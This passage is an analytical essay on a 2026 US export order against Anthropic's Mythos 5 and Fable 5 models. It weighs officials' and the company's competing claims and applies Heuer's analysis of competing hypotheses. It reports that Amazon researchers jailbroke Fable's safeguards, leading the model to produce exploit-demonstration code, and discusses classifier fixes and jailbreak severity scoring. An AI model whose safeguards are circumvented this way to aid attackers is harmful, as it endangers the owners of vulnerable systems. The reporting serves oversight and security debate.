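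Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). Three days later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). He let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios. Fable stayed blocked until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick confirmed this on X (Bove, 2026). Fable was available to the public again the next day.

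### How much warning Anthropic had

Unnamed people are still the only sources for both the officials' account of hours of persuasion and the company's account of a 90-minute ultimatum. Officials repeated their account to Politico, calling the order "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the privacy association IAPP.

In July a US official gave Axios a third version, which does not fully support either side. According to the official, Lutnick called Amodei on Trump's instructions, told him the problem needed fixing fast, and warned him that a letter was coming. This account includes neither hours of pleading nor a 90-minute limit, though it does not rule out either.

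The same official said that Amodei called Lutnick back after the letter arrived, having realised that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. On paper the order restricted only foreign nationals, so an observer could suspect that Anthropic had cut off Americans to make a point. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allowed that the shutdown might also serve a political purpose. But the official was defending the order and had little reason to invent the exchange, so the account supports Anthropic's claim that the order forced a complete shutdown.

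Fortune (2026) reported that other anonymous officials portrayed Amodei as refusing to make himself available when the White House called. Anthropic disputed this. He may have missed a call, but a refusal to talk would contradict the officials who say they argued with him for hours and the one who described his two conversations with Lutnick.

Some coverage also makes the 90-minute deadline look better established than it is. The technology site TechSpot reported it as fact, as did Herrera and Nolan in one passage, but the only sources anyone has described are people close to Anthropic.

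### What officials told the company

Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy seen by Bloomberg, supports this, reporting that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown adds that he did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop or produce, although the legal definition of "technology" depends on whether there is one.

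It is harder to establish what officials said aloud. Anthropic's source described a Friday afternoon call in which officials gave almost no details, but by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Nolan, citing Politico, describes calls in which Amodei argued that Amazon's bypass was narrow, so at some point both sides were discussing the same flaw. Officials may have been vague at first and specific later, or Anthropic may have worked out the subject from Amazon's earlier notice. The company claimed only that officials gave it no written evidence, which could be true even if it knew what worried them.

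### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The most specific accusation came from a named source, David Sacks, a White House adviser who had clashed with Anthropic before. He wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

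Sacks combined two requests that need separate answers. One was to withdraw the model, and Anthropic's own account supports his claim that the company declined. Fable was still online when the letter arrived, almost three hours after the reported deadline. That night the company wrote, perhaps rightly, that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

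It is still unclear whether Anthropic also refused to fix the flaw. An official who thought the flaw dangerous could easily have heard "other models can do this too" as a refusal, while an engineer might have meant it as a technical answer. Anthropic's later work on a fix is weak evidence of what it was willing to do on Friday, because by then its best products were offline. That work does show that the choice Sacks described was hardly a choice if the 90-minute limit was real, because Anthropic had to train a new classifier and approval took more than two weeks. The US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing centre, rejected the first changes.

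### How serious the jailbreak was

Officials had serious grounds for alarm. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and Amazon got past some of them within two days. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that another researcher also claimed a jailbreak within days. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a small gap in Fable's safeguards matters more than a similar gap in a less dangerous model's.

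On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The company may have learned more in between, but readers of the first statement alone would have underestimated how serious the finding was.

Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, reviewed it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She wrote that Amazon's researchers had tested the models on code with publicly known flaws and on new code with planted flaws. She described the output as scripts for testing repairs, which defenders need every day. A script that proves a flaw exists can help a defender or an attacker, so she and Anthropic may have been describing the same code.

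Axios reported that officials dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", but that label has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic later said its new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests, and in July Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails". Her original review carries more weight because she was willing to criticise the fix and did not simply take the company's side.

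Anthropic also reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It said every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, and it named at least eight of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Publishing a false result would be risky because an outsider with Amazon's report could repeat these tests, and OpenAI has no reason to protect Anthropic.

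Anthropic's tests showed that what Amazon obtained was ordinary, but not what a determined attacker could have obtained from Fable by the same method on harder targets. A test that every model passes cannot show how much more the strongest one can do. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker can use them and how easily others can find them. Amazon's method scores low on the first by Anthropic's tests, but Amazon found it quickly, which suggests a higher score on the last.

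More than 100 security professionals signed a letter asking Commerce to lift the order, writing that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their signatures are good evidence that such abilities are widespread, but almost no evidence about what Amazon found.

The government has published no tests. At the House hearing in July, Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks, and when a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Agencies had been testing Mythos since the spring, so they may well have done an evaluation before Jassy called. But if officials first tested the Amazon flaw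 after hearing of it on Thursday, they had about a day to do it.

The public has only secondhand accounts of CAISI's view. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The unnamed official cited by Axios said CAISI had found the first changes inadequate. These accounts could both be true if the system was strong but had one gap that still worried the testers. Anthropic would have taken a risk by misrepresenting an agency whose goodwill it needs, but "extraordinarily strong" is the company's summary, and neither account quotes a CAISI document.

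### Whether officials knew that Fable was coming

A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times before the release, and Anthropic later claimed "explicit approval". The claim of notice is easier to believe because Anthropic wrote on 12 June, under its own name, that it had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Several agencies could have contradicted that statement if it were false.

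Axios did not report who gave the approval or in what form. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order on reviewing new models, but that order was voluntary and only a week old when Fable came out, so a full 30-day review would have delayed the launch. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the release. One agency could therefore have cleared Fable while another was trying to stop it, and both sides could be truthful about "the government" while referring to different agencies.

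### The partner list and SK Telecom

On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, on the news site Semafor, that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He had one unnamed source. Nolan's summary of Semafor's reporting said the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's article, as updated that evening, does not connect the group to the jailbreak. An Anthropic spokesperson told him the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

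Two days later the Washington Post published a less dramatic account, citing two anonymous White House officials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. The administration had reportedly approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more already had it. Anthropic did not name them for several days, according to SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, and officials began to consider export controls. One of the additional organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company.

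The two groups total about 161, close to the 150 new members that Anthropic announced on 2 June. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out the Post's disclosure that Jeff Bezos owns the newspaper, since the Post's story shifted attention from Amazon's warning to Anthropic's conduct. But readers do not have to trust the Post for the main fact, because a source close to Anthropic confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request.

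Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Wired also reported that Anthropic complied immediately and that nobody had threatened export controls at that point. The White House had told Axios that it did threaten them, which the source close to Anthropic denied. Wired may have relied on the same person. Officials could also have discussed controls among themselves, as the Post described, without telling Anthropic. The company would then have been surprised on 12 June even though the idea was weeks old.

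The White House said SK Telecom had "direct ties" to the Chinese Communist Party, and SK Telecom said it had no ties to China. Tom's Hardware found that SK Telecom had $1.9 million of Chinese revenue in 2024, seven employees in China and an investment of about $17 million in a joint venture formed with state-owned China Unicom. SK Telecom's parent group has much larger Chinese interests. SK Telecom's denial is too sweeping, but none of this shows a direct link to the Party.

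### The claim about classified systems

A more alarming claim also circulated, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. Some readers took this as the real reason for the order.

The claim goes back to Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, the day before the order, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. The Economist reported the remark, and TechSpot then repeated it, writing that Senate testimony had "reframed everything". In that version, the systems were the NSA's own and the attack was an authorised exercise. Defense One also quoted Warner. All these reports come from one senator's account of what one general told him.

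The only possible second source came on 23 June, when an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, according to the AP story, which the Winnipeg Free Press carried as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Finding vulnerabilities is much less than breaking into almost everything. The official's account makes the weaker claim plausible, but Warner's version remains unconfirmed.

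Even Warner's version would not show that Amazon's jailbreak was serious, because it concerns government testers' use of Mythos, not what a member of the public could get out of Fable. Warner did not treat it as a justification for the order either. He told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about whether security concerns were driving it.

### Where each claim stands

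In the tables, a claim is confirmed if a document or the opposing side's account supports it, and refuted if a document or the same side's other statements contradict it. All other claims are open, however likely they seem. Dividing the claims differently would change the totals.

| Claim by officials or their allies | Standing | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| They tried for hours to persuade Anthropic before the order | Open | Unnamed officials |
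| Amodei would not make himself available | Refuted | Other officials describe talking to him that day |
| Anthropic would not withdraw Fable | Confirmed | Anthropic's own timeline and statement |
| Anthropic would not fix the flaw | Open | Sacks, by name; an unnamed source denies it |
| The jailbreak exposed dangerous Mythos abilities | Open | Unnamed sources and unpublished tests |
| The order rested on the government's own evaluation | Open | Kessler, by name, without a document |
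| They had threatened export controls weeks earlier | Open | The White House, with no named official |
| Anthropic gave Mythos to a carrier that officials distrusted | Confirmed | A source close to Anthropic agrees |
| That carrier had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party | Open | The White House, with no published evidence |

| Claim by Anthropic or its allies | Standing | What it rests on |
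|---|---|---|
| A 90-minute ultimatum came without earlier warning | Open | Unnamed sources |
| The letter did not explain the security concern | Confirmed | The text of the letter |
| Officials gave only verbal evidence of a jailbreak | Open | Anthropic's statement |
| The order forced a shutdown for everyone | Confirmed | A US official's account of Lutnick's call |
| Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the issue | Open | An unnamed source |
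| Amazon's technique had found only known, minor flaws | Refuted | Anthropic's fuller description on 30 June |
| Weaker models could do the same | Open | Anthropic's tests, with support from Moussouris |
| Officials had notice of the release | Open | An unnamed source and Anthropic's mention of joint testing |
| Officials explicitly approved the release | Open | Anthropic's word |
| CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Open | Anthropic's summary |
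| Officials did not raise Chinese access in the June talks | Open | An Anthropic spokesperson |

Each side has had two claims confirmed and one refuted. Six claims by officials and their allies are still open, as are eight by Anthropic and its allies.

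## Comparing rival explanations of the export order

The claims about June that documents or opponents have confirmed fit several quite different motives, so an observer who wants to know why Lutnick issued the order has to compare the explanations. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a structured analytic technique for doing this, a written step-by-step method meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Richards Heuer (1999), who spent his career at the CIA, devised it and set out its eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book on the psychology of intelligence analysis.

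Heuer says most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it and stop when they find some. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) scores each piece of evidence against every explanation and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Experiments have offered little evidence that ACH corrects bias, but it leaves a record that other people can check and dispute.

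### Steps 1 and 2: explanations and evidence

Heuer tells analysts to list every possible explanation before judging any, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds. He warns that more than seven may be too many to manage. An outsider working alone can use the explanations that officials, the company and its critics gave in June, most of which fall under five.

The officials' own explanation is that Amazon's jailbreak put dangerous abilities in the public's hands. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, summarising Politico's reporting, says officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites several sources who said the government had told Anthropic that Fable's release would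 be the first test of the June executive order. If so, officials had reason to expect a cautious response when a flaw appeared.

Under the access explanation, distrust over who had received Mythos had already decided the matter. Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026) reported that, according to a person close to the administration, Amazon's finding and the quarrel over SK Telecom together convinced the White House it could not trust Anthropic with its most advanced technology. SK Telecom had also invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, which a suspicious official could have connected with its place on the partner list.

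The pressure explanation is that officials wanted to punish Anthropic or gain leverage over it. Two days after the order, Hegseth posted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building" and that every passing day proved it right, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global reported. Neither remark shows what Lutnick intended on 12 June, because Hegseth did not issue the order and Kessler was describing its effect on other companies.

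The outside-interest explanation is that a competitor or investor may have driven the order for commercial reasons. Amazon gave the warning, and other companies that Axios did not name also called officials.

The haste explanation is that officials improvised because they had no procedure for a flaw in a model already on sale. The June executive order covered only reviews before release. Axios described the export order as "a blunt instrument being hastily deployed instead of a scalpel". In a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export-control expert said that Commerce had never before used the emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited.

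The alarm about Mythos and classified systems can count as part of the danger explanation, because it would explain why officials took a small gap in Fable's safeguards so seriously.

In step 2, Heuer asks what an observer should expect to see, or not see, if each explanation were true. Asking this brings up evidence that got little news coverage. If access was the reason for the order, officials should have raised it with Anthropic. If the jailbreak was the reason, the order had no obvious need to cover Mythos 5, which was never on general sale. The lack of a published technical evaluation fits every explanation, because officials would probably keep a real evaluation secret and could not publish one that did not exist.

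### Steps 3 and 4: the matrix

In step 3, the analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row. Here a plus means the evidence would be unsurprising if the explanation were true, a minus means it would be surprising, and a double minus means it would be very surprising.

| Evidence | Source | Danger | Access | Pressure | Outside interest | Haste |
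|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter cited a risk of foreign military-intelligence use | The letter | + | + | + | + | + |
| The order covered one company | The letter | + | + | + | + | + |
| It covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5 | The letter | − | + | + | + | + |
| The NSA pressed for emergency controls before Fable's release | Unnamed officials | + | + | + | − | − |
| The administration and Anthropic had been feuding | Public record | + | + | + | + | + |
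| Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable before sending the order | Sacks, by name | + | + | − | + | + |
| Officials did not raise Chinese access in the talks | Anthropic spokesperson | + | − | + | + | + |
| Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic | Public record | + | + | + | −− | + |
| Commerce held no interagency review | Kessler, by name | + | + | + | + | + |
| Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days in return for safeguards and commitments | Lutnick's letters | + | + | + | − | + |

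The danger explanation gets a minus because a jailbreak of Fable gave officials no new reason to take Mythos 5 away from partners who were supposed to have its full abilities. Commerce also let approved organisations use Mythos again four days before it released Fable. It seems to have had separate worries about who had Mythos and how well Anthropic had secured Fable.

The reported NSA pressure came before Amazon's warning, which counts against the outside-interest explanation. It also counts against haste, because a government already discussing emergency controls had some time to prepare. It gets a plus for the pressure explanation because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, whose secretary was fighting Anthropic in court. That plus is debatable because the agency also had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found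 flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), and so had a practical reason to want the model kept secure.

The withdrawal request gets a minus under "pressure" because officials who want to hurt a company have little reason to let it avoid the harm by acting first. If distrust over partners led to the order, it is odd that officials said nothing about Chinese access, though they may have been protecting intelligence or may have thought that Anthropic had dealt with the problem by cutting off SK Telecom.

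The outside interest explanation gets a double minus because Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so Andy Jassy's warning put his own company's money at risk. He also raised concerns about every leading lab's models, according to Herrera and Nolan. A rival would have wanted the ban to last, but Anthropic says Amazon helped it review the report and is now helping to draft an industry standard for rating jailbreaks.

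This evidence doesn't cover the other companies that called. Heuer distinguishes disproved explanations from unproven ones and advises keeping the unproven ones under consideration. The evidence goes a long way towards disproving a commercial plot by Amazon, but a plot by an unnamed rival remains unproven.

In step 4, the analyst rewords the explanations where necessary and removes evidence that does not help choose between them. Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one explanation than under its rivals. In Heuer's example, a fever has little diagnostic value because it shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide which illness it is.

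Four rows drop out on this test. The rule that Lutnick used concerns military-intelligence uses, so he had to cite such a risk whatever his motive. Heuer likewise discounted a promise by Saddam Hussein in an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate for a 1993 US bombing, because Saddam might have promised not to retaliate whether or not he planned to. Reuters, which saw Lutnick's letter, reported that he feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. A person close to Anthropic told Wired that the letter does not mention China. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick cited only the rule and Reuters named countries that the rule covers.

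Many people took the order's limit to one company as a sign of targeting, and Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. But an "is informed" letter goes to one company by design, and officials said they spared other models because those models fell short of Mythos. OpenAI also went through government reviews of its own model and called them unsustainable, Axios reported.

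The feud does not help us choose between the explanations, because it had been going on for months regardless of what officials were thinking on 12 June. The lack of an interagency review does not help either, because Commerce does not need one for such letters. Kessler explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, which is a separate process.

The pressure explanation needs rewording because it combines punishment and leverage, which predict different endings to the order. A government that only wanted to punish Anthropic had little reason to stop after 18 days, while one that wanted leverage would stop when it got something, as happened here. Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had agreed to work on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman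 of Reuters. He also reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and a significant amount of computing power for government tests. If the pressure column were split, punishment would have two minuses and leverage one.

### Step 5: counting the minuses

Heuer's rule is that the explanation with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Outside interest has four minuses, and danger, access, pressure and haste have one each, so the rule eliminates outside interest and leaves the other four tied.

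He calls the count a rough ranking and tells analysts to reconsider how serious each minus is. The text of the order is evidence against danger, though defenders of that explanation can reply that Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. The evidence against pressure is a request that Sacks described under his own name, and Anthropic's conduct that day supports his account. The evidence against access is a company spokesperson's statement. The minus against haste comes only from unnamed officials quoted in one newspaper, so haste has the least against it, by a small margin.

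### Putting probabilities in the cells

Heuer also offers a finer version, in which the analyst estimates how probable each item would be if each explanation were true. A coarse scale is enough here: 0.9 for expected, 0.6 for fairly likely, 0.3 for surprising and 0.1 for very surprising. Dividing one cell by another in the same row gives the likelihood ratio between two explanations. Multiplying the scores in each column combines the items by Bayes' rule. If the explanations start with equal priors, dividing each product by the sum of the products gives that explanation's probability. The letter's stated reason would score 0.9 under every explanation, so leaving it out does not change the result.

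| Evidence | Danger | Access | Pressure | Outside interest | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mythos 5 included | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| NSA pressure before release | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Earlier feud | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Request to withdraw came first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chinese access not raised | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
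| Amazon's investment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| No interagency review | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Lifted after 18 days | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Product of the column | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| Probability from equal priors | 22% | 22% | 22% | 1% | 33% |

Haste is still the leading explanation, but there is a two-in-three chance that it is wrong. Its advantage comes from the last two items. Hurried officials are the most likely to skip a consultation that the rules do not require, and they would probably welcome a way out once technical staff had met.

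The numbers also show a fault in step 4, which discards items that fit every explanation even though they may fit some better than others. The feud is unsurprising under every explanation, but it is one and a half times as probable if officials wanted to hurt the company, and a plus sign cannot show that difference. If the analyst multiplies only the six rows left after step 4, danger leads with 36% and haste falls to 24%. Two of the discarded rows, the limit to one company and the missing review, had favoured haste over danger.

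Only the NSA row depends on unnamed officials. Removing it changes the ranking substantially, as the second row of the next table shows.

| Version | Danger | Access | Pressure | Outside interest | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine rows | 22% | 22% | 22% | 1% | 33% |
| Without the NSA report | 17% | 12% | 17% | 2% | 52% |
| Without the NSA report or Anthropic's spokesperson | 14% | 28% | 14% | 2% | 42% |
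| Only the six rows kept in step 4 | 36% | 24% | 16% | 1% | 24% |
| Danger's score for Mythos 5 raised from 0.3 to 0.6 | 36% | 18% | 18% | 1% | 27% |
| Pressure's score for the request raised from 0.3 to 0.6 | 18% | 18% | 36% | 1% | 27% |

Without the unnamed officials, haste rises to 52% and access falls from a tie for second place to fourth. A stricter observer would also ignore Anthropic's spokesperson, whom the press did not name and who spoke for a party to the dispute. Access then returns to second place with 28%. Much of the case for access therefore depends on what unnamed officials told one newspaper, while Anthropic's own statements supply much of the case against it.

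### Step 6: how much the answer depends on the scorer

Heuer's sixth step is to find the few items of evidence the result depends on and ask what would follow if they were wrong or meant something else. The last two rows of the table do this by changing one cell by one step.

A supporter of the administration could reasonably say that an order aimed at Fable's abilities had to cover Mythos too, because the same model produces them. Raising that score to 0.6 puts danger first at 36%. A supporter of Anthropic could just as reasonably say that a hostile government would demand a product's withdrawal within 90 minutes, expecting the company to refuse. Raising that score instead puts pressure first, also at 36%. Two honest people could therefore agree on 44 of the 45 scores and still disagree about which explanation is most likely.

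The second argument depends on how much warning Anthropic had, which is unsettled. The matrix at least shows the two supporters which fact they disagree about. Heuer counts this among the method's advantages.

### Motives that overlap

The percentages are valid only if exactly one explanation is true, which may not be the case. Officials could have judged the jailbreak dangerous and also acted in haste. Wired's source close to the administration attributed the order to the partner list and the jailbreak together.

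Danger explains why officials wanted Fable withdrawn, while haste explains why they did it with a worldwide licence requirement that covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and a second model. Haste is a poor explanation for why officials acted at all, since they would still have needed a reason to hurry.

Combining the danger and haste explanations removes every minus from the matrix, because danger accounts for the NSA's earlier alarm and haste accounts for the unnecessary inclusion of Mythos. But adding a motive can only remove minuses. A story in which officials were frightened, distrustful, vindictive and rushed would also have none, and it would fit almost anything they might have done. Counting minuses favors the most elaborate story, so a combined explanation needs some evidence that each part made a difference.

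### Evidence that comes from the same place

Multiplying down a column treats each row as independent evidence, but some of these rows overlap. The request to withdraw Fable and the silence about Chinese access both describe the same talks. If officials spoke only about the jailbreak, that single fact explains both rows. Multiplied separately, the two rows make the evidence 4.5 times as probable under danger as under access. Counting them as one item might reduce that ratio to 3.

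The same thing happens with the evidence for pressure. The feud and the order's limit to one company each favour pressure over danger by 1.5 to 1, or 2.25 to 1 together. But if officials looked only at Anthropic because they were hostile to it, the two rows partly repeat the same fact. This overlap matters more as the list gets longer, because an analyst can make a favourite explanation look stronger by splitting its evidence into smaller pieces.

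### Evidence that someone could have planted

A party that knows what evidence observers will look for can supply it. An official who wanted the order to seem carefully considered could easily tell a reporter that the NSA had asked for controls before the release, and no outsider could check the claim. In the matrix, that one report lowers the probability of haste by 19 percentage points. Anthropic could also gain by saying that nobody had mentioned Chinese access, because the access explanation reflects badly on its choice of partners.

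There is no sign that either party invented anything. Heuer notes that this proves little, because a well-planned deception should leave none. He suggests adding a column to the table for how easily someone could fake or conceal each item. Lutnick's signed letters and Amazon's investment would be hard to fake, but a source could easily make up an account of an agency's private advice.

The same reasoning applies to the lack of evidence for pressure. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer says analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations that India was hiding. Nobody has published a message in which officials connect the June order to the Pentagon fight. If they had written one, it would probably still be in a government file, so the lack of a published message counts only slightly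 against the pressure explanation. Sacks's denial of any connection is about as weak as evidence.

### Step 7: reporting all the explanations

Step 7 is to report how likely every explanation is, including the rejected ones. Heuer notes that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance, so he prefers numbers. In the six versions above, haste ranges from 24% to 52%, danger and pressure from 14% to 36%, access from 12% to 28%, and outside interest from 1% to 2%. The last range is too narrow, because it depends on Amazon's investment and barely accounts for the companies that Axios did not name. An estimate of under 10% would better reflect that uncertainty.

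Heuer also writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." The explanation that needs the fewest unproved assumptions is that Amazon's report alarmed officials, who had no procedure for a flaw in a released model and used a measure much broader than the problem. Earlier quarrels with Anthropic probably made them quicker to treat its technical objections as a refusal. It is still unclear whether anyone also welcomed the chance to hurt the company. A journalist could defend writing that the order looked improvised, but the evidence does not support calling it either retaliation or a purely technical judgement.

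### Step 8: the documents that would change the answer

The last step is to name in advance the evidence that would change the analyst's mind, which makes it harder to explain that evidence away later. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, similarly set out the evidence they wanted in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked Lutnick twelve questions, including which technical evaluations lay behind the order, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether other models had similar abilities, and whether other developers would receive such letters. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hear them in a classified session. They did not ask for earlier drafts of the order or for a list of the companies that had called officials.

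| Document | What it would have to show | Explanation that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier drafts of the order, or a written NSA request | A date before Amazon's warning on 11 June | Access |
| The government's evaluation of the jailbreak | A date before the order, and abilities that other public models lacked | Danger |
| Messages between officials on 11 and 12 June | Talk of the Pentagon fight, or of what they could get from Anthropic | Pressure |
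| Records of the other companies' calls | A direct rival asking for a ban | Outside interest |
| A log of the calls on 12 June | A first call at 1 p.m. and no discussion of narrower measures | Haste |

Finding an early draft would change the result most, and it would replace an unnamed official's word with a dated document. Suppose the chance that such a draft exists is 50% if the access explanation is right, 25% if the pressure explanation is, and 5% if any of the others is. Finding one would then raise the probability of the access explanation from 22% to 57% and lower that of the haste explanation from 33% to 9%.

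The evaluation comes next, and Congress should find it easier to ask for because Kessler has said that one exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a strong evaluation was finished before the order if danger is the right explanation, and a 10% chance otherwise. Reading such an evaluation would raise the probability of the danger explanation from 22% to 58%. If the earliest evaluation dated from after 12 June, danger would become a less likely explanation and haste a more likely one.

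Outsiders can test the officials' explanation without leaked information by watching how Commerce treats other companies. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. If a rival's comparable model is jailbroken in a similar way and stays on sale, the officials' reason for restricting only Anthropic becomes much harder to believe.

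## Whether structured techniques reduce bias

Changing one of the 45 scores in the matrix for the June order put a different explanation first. The matrix could still be the better way to work, because people who weigh the evidence in their heads have to make the same judgement, often without noticing. Researchers have tested whether structured techniques work better by comparing people who use one with similar people who do not.

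### Origins and promises

American intelligence officers, including Heuer, introduced the techniques as optional aids. Agencies took them more seriously after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government had justified with mistaken intelligence about weapons. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), Congress required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques in 2004, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

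ACH is one of many structured techniques. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and question it. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view. US officials wrote in a 2009 training guide that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for handling large amounts of data, but cited no evidence. They also said it would help analysts overcome confirmation bias and avoid relying too much on whatever they read first.

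Heuer noted in 2009 that no agency had the authority or money to test the techniques. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that no agency they asked about was yet routinely measuring how the techniques affected its work. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, his co-author on a textbook, argued that a technique has "face validity" if it was designed to counter a proven error in human thinking and appears to do so. That is a fair reason to try a technique, but only a controlled test can show whether it actually counters the error.

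### An explosion on a battleship

The bias Heuer worried about occurs in fairly realistic work. In 1989 Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave pairs of US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario with three routes an enemy might take. The analysts chose the most likely route, then received three batches of reports that supported the two leading routes equally. Their confidence should have stayed about the same, but it tended to rise whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised reports that contradicted their choice, but gave them less weight.

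In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces this bias. Lehner and colleagues published the experiment in a journal in 2008. The participants were 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Twelve, chosen at random, took a short ACH tutorial and used the matrix, and the other twelve did not.

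All 24 participants investigated the explosion that hit the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. The three possible explanations were that a crewman rammed the powder into the gun too hard, that friction caused a spark, or that someone planted a device. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and, after each batch, divided 100 points among the explanations. The researchers chose early evidence that favoured ramming and sabotage, and later evidence that counted against both more than against friction. By the researchers' own scoring, friction should have ranked first at the end.

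Among ACH users, friction rose from 23 points to 32, while among the others it fell from 30 to 29, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups still thought ramming most likely.

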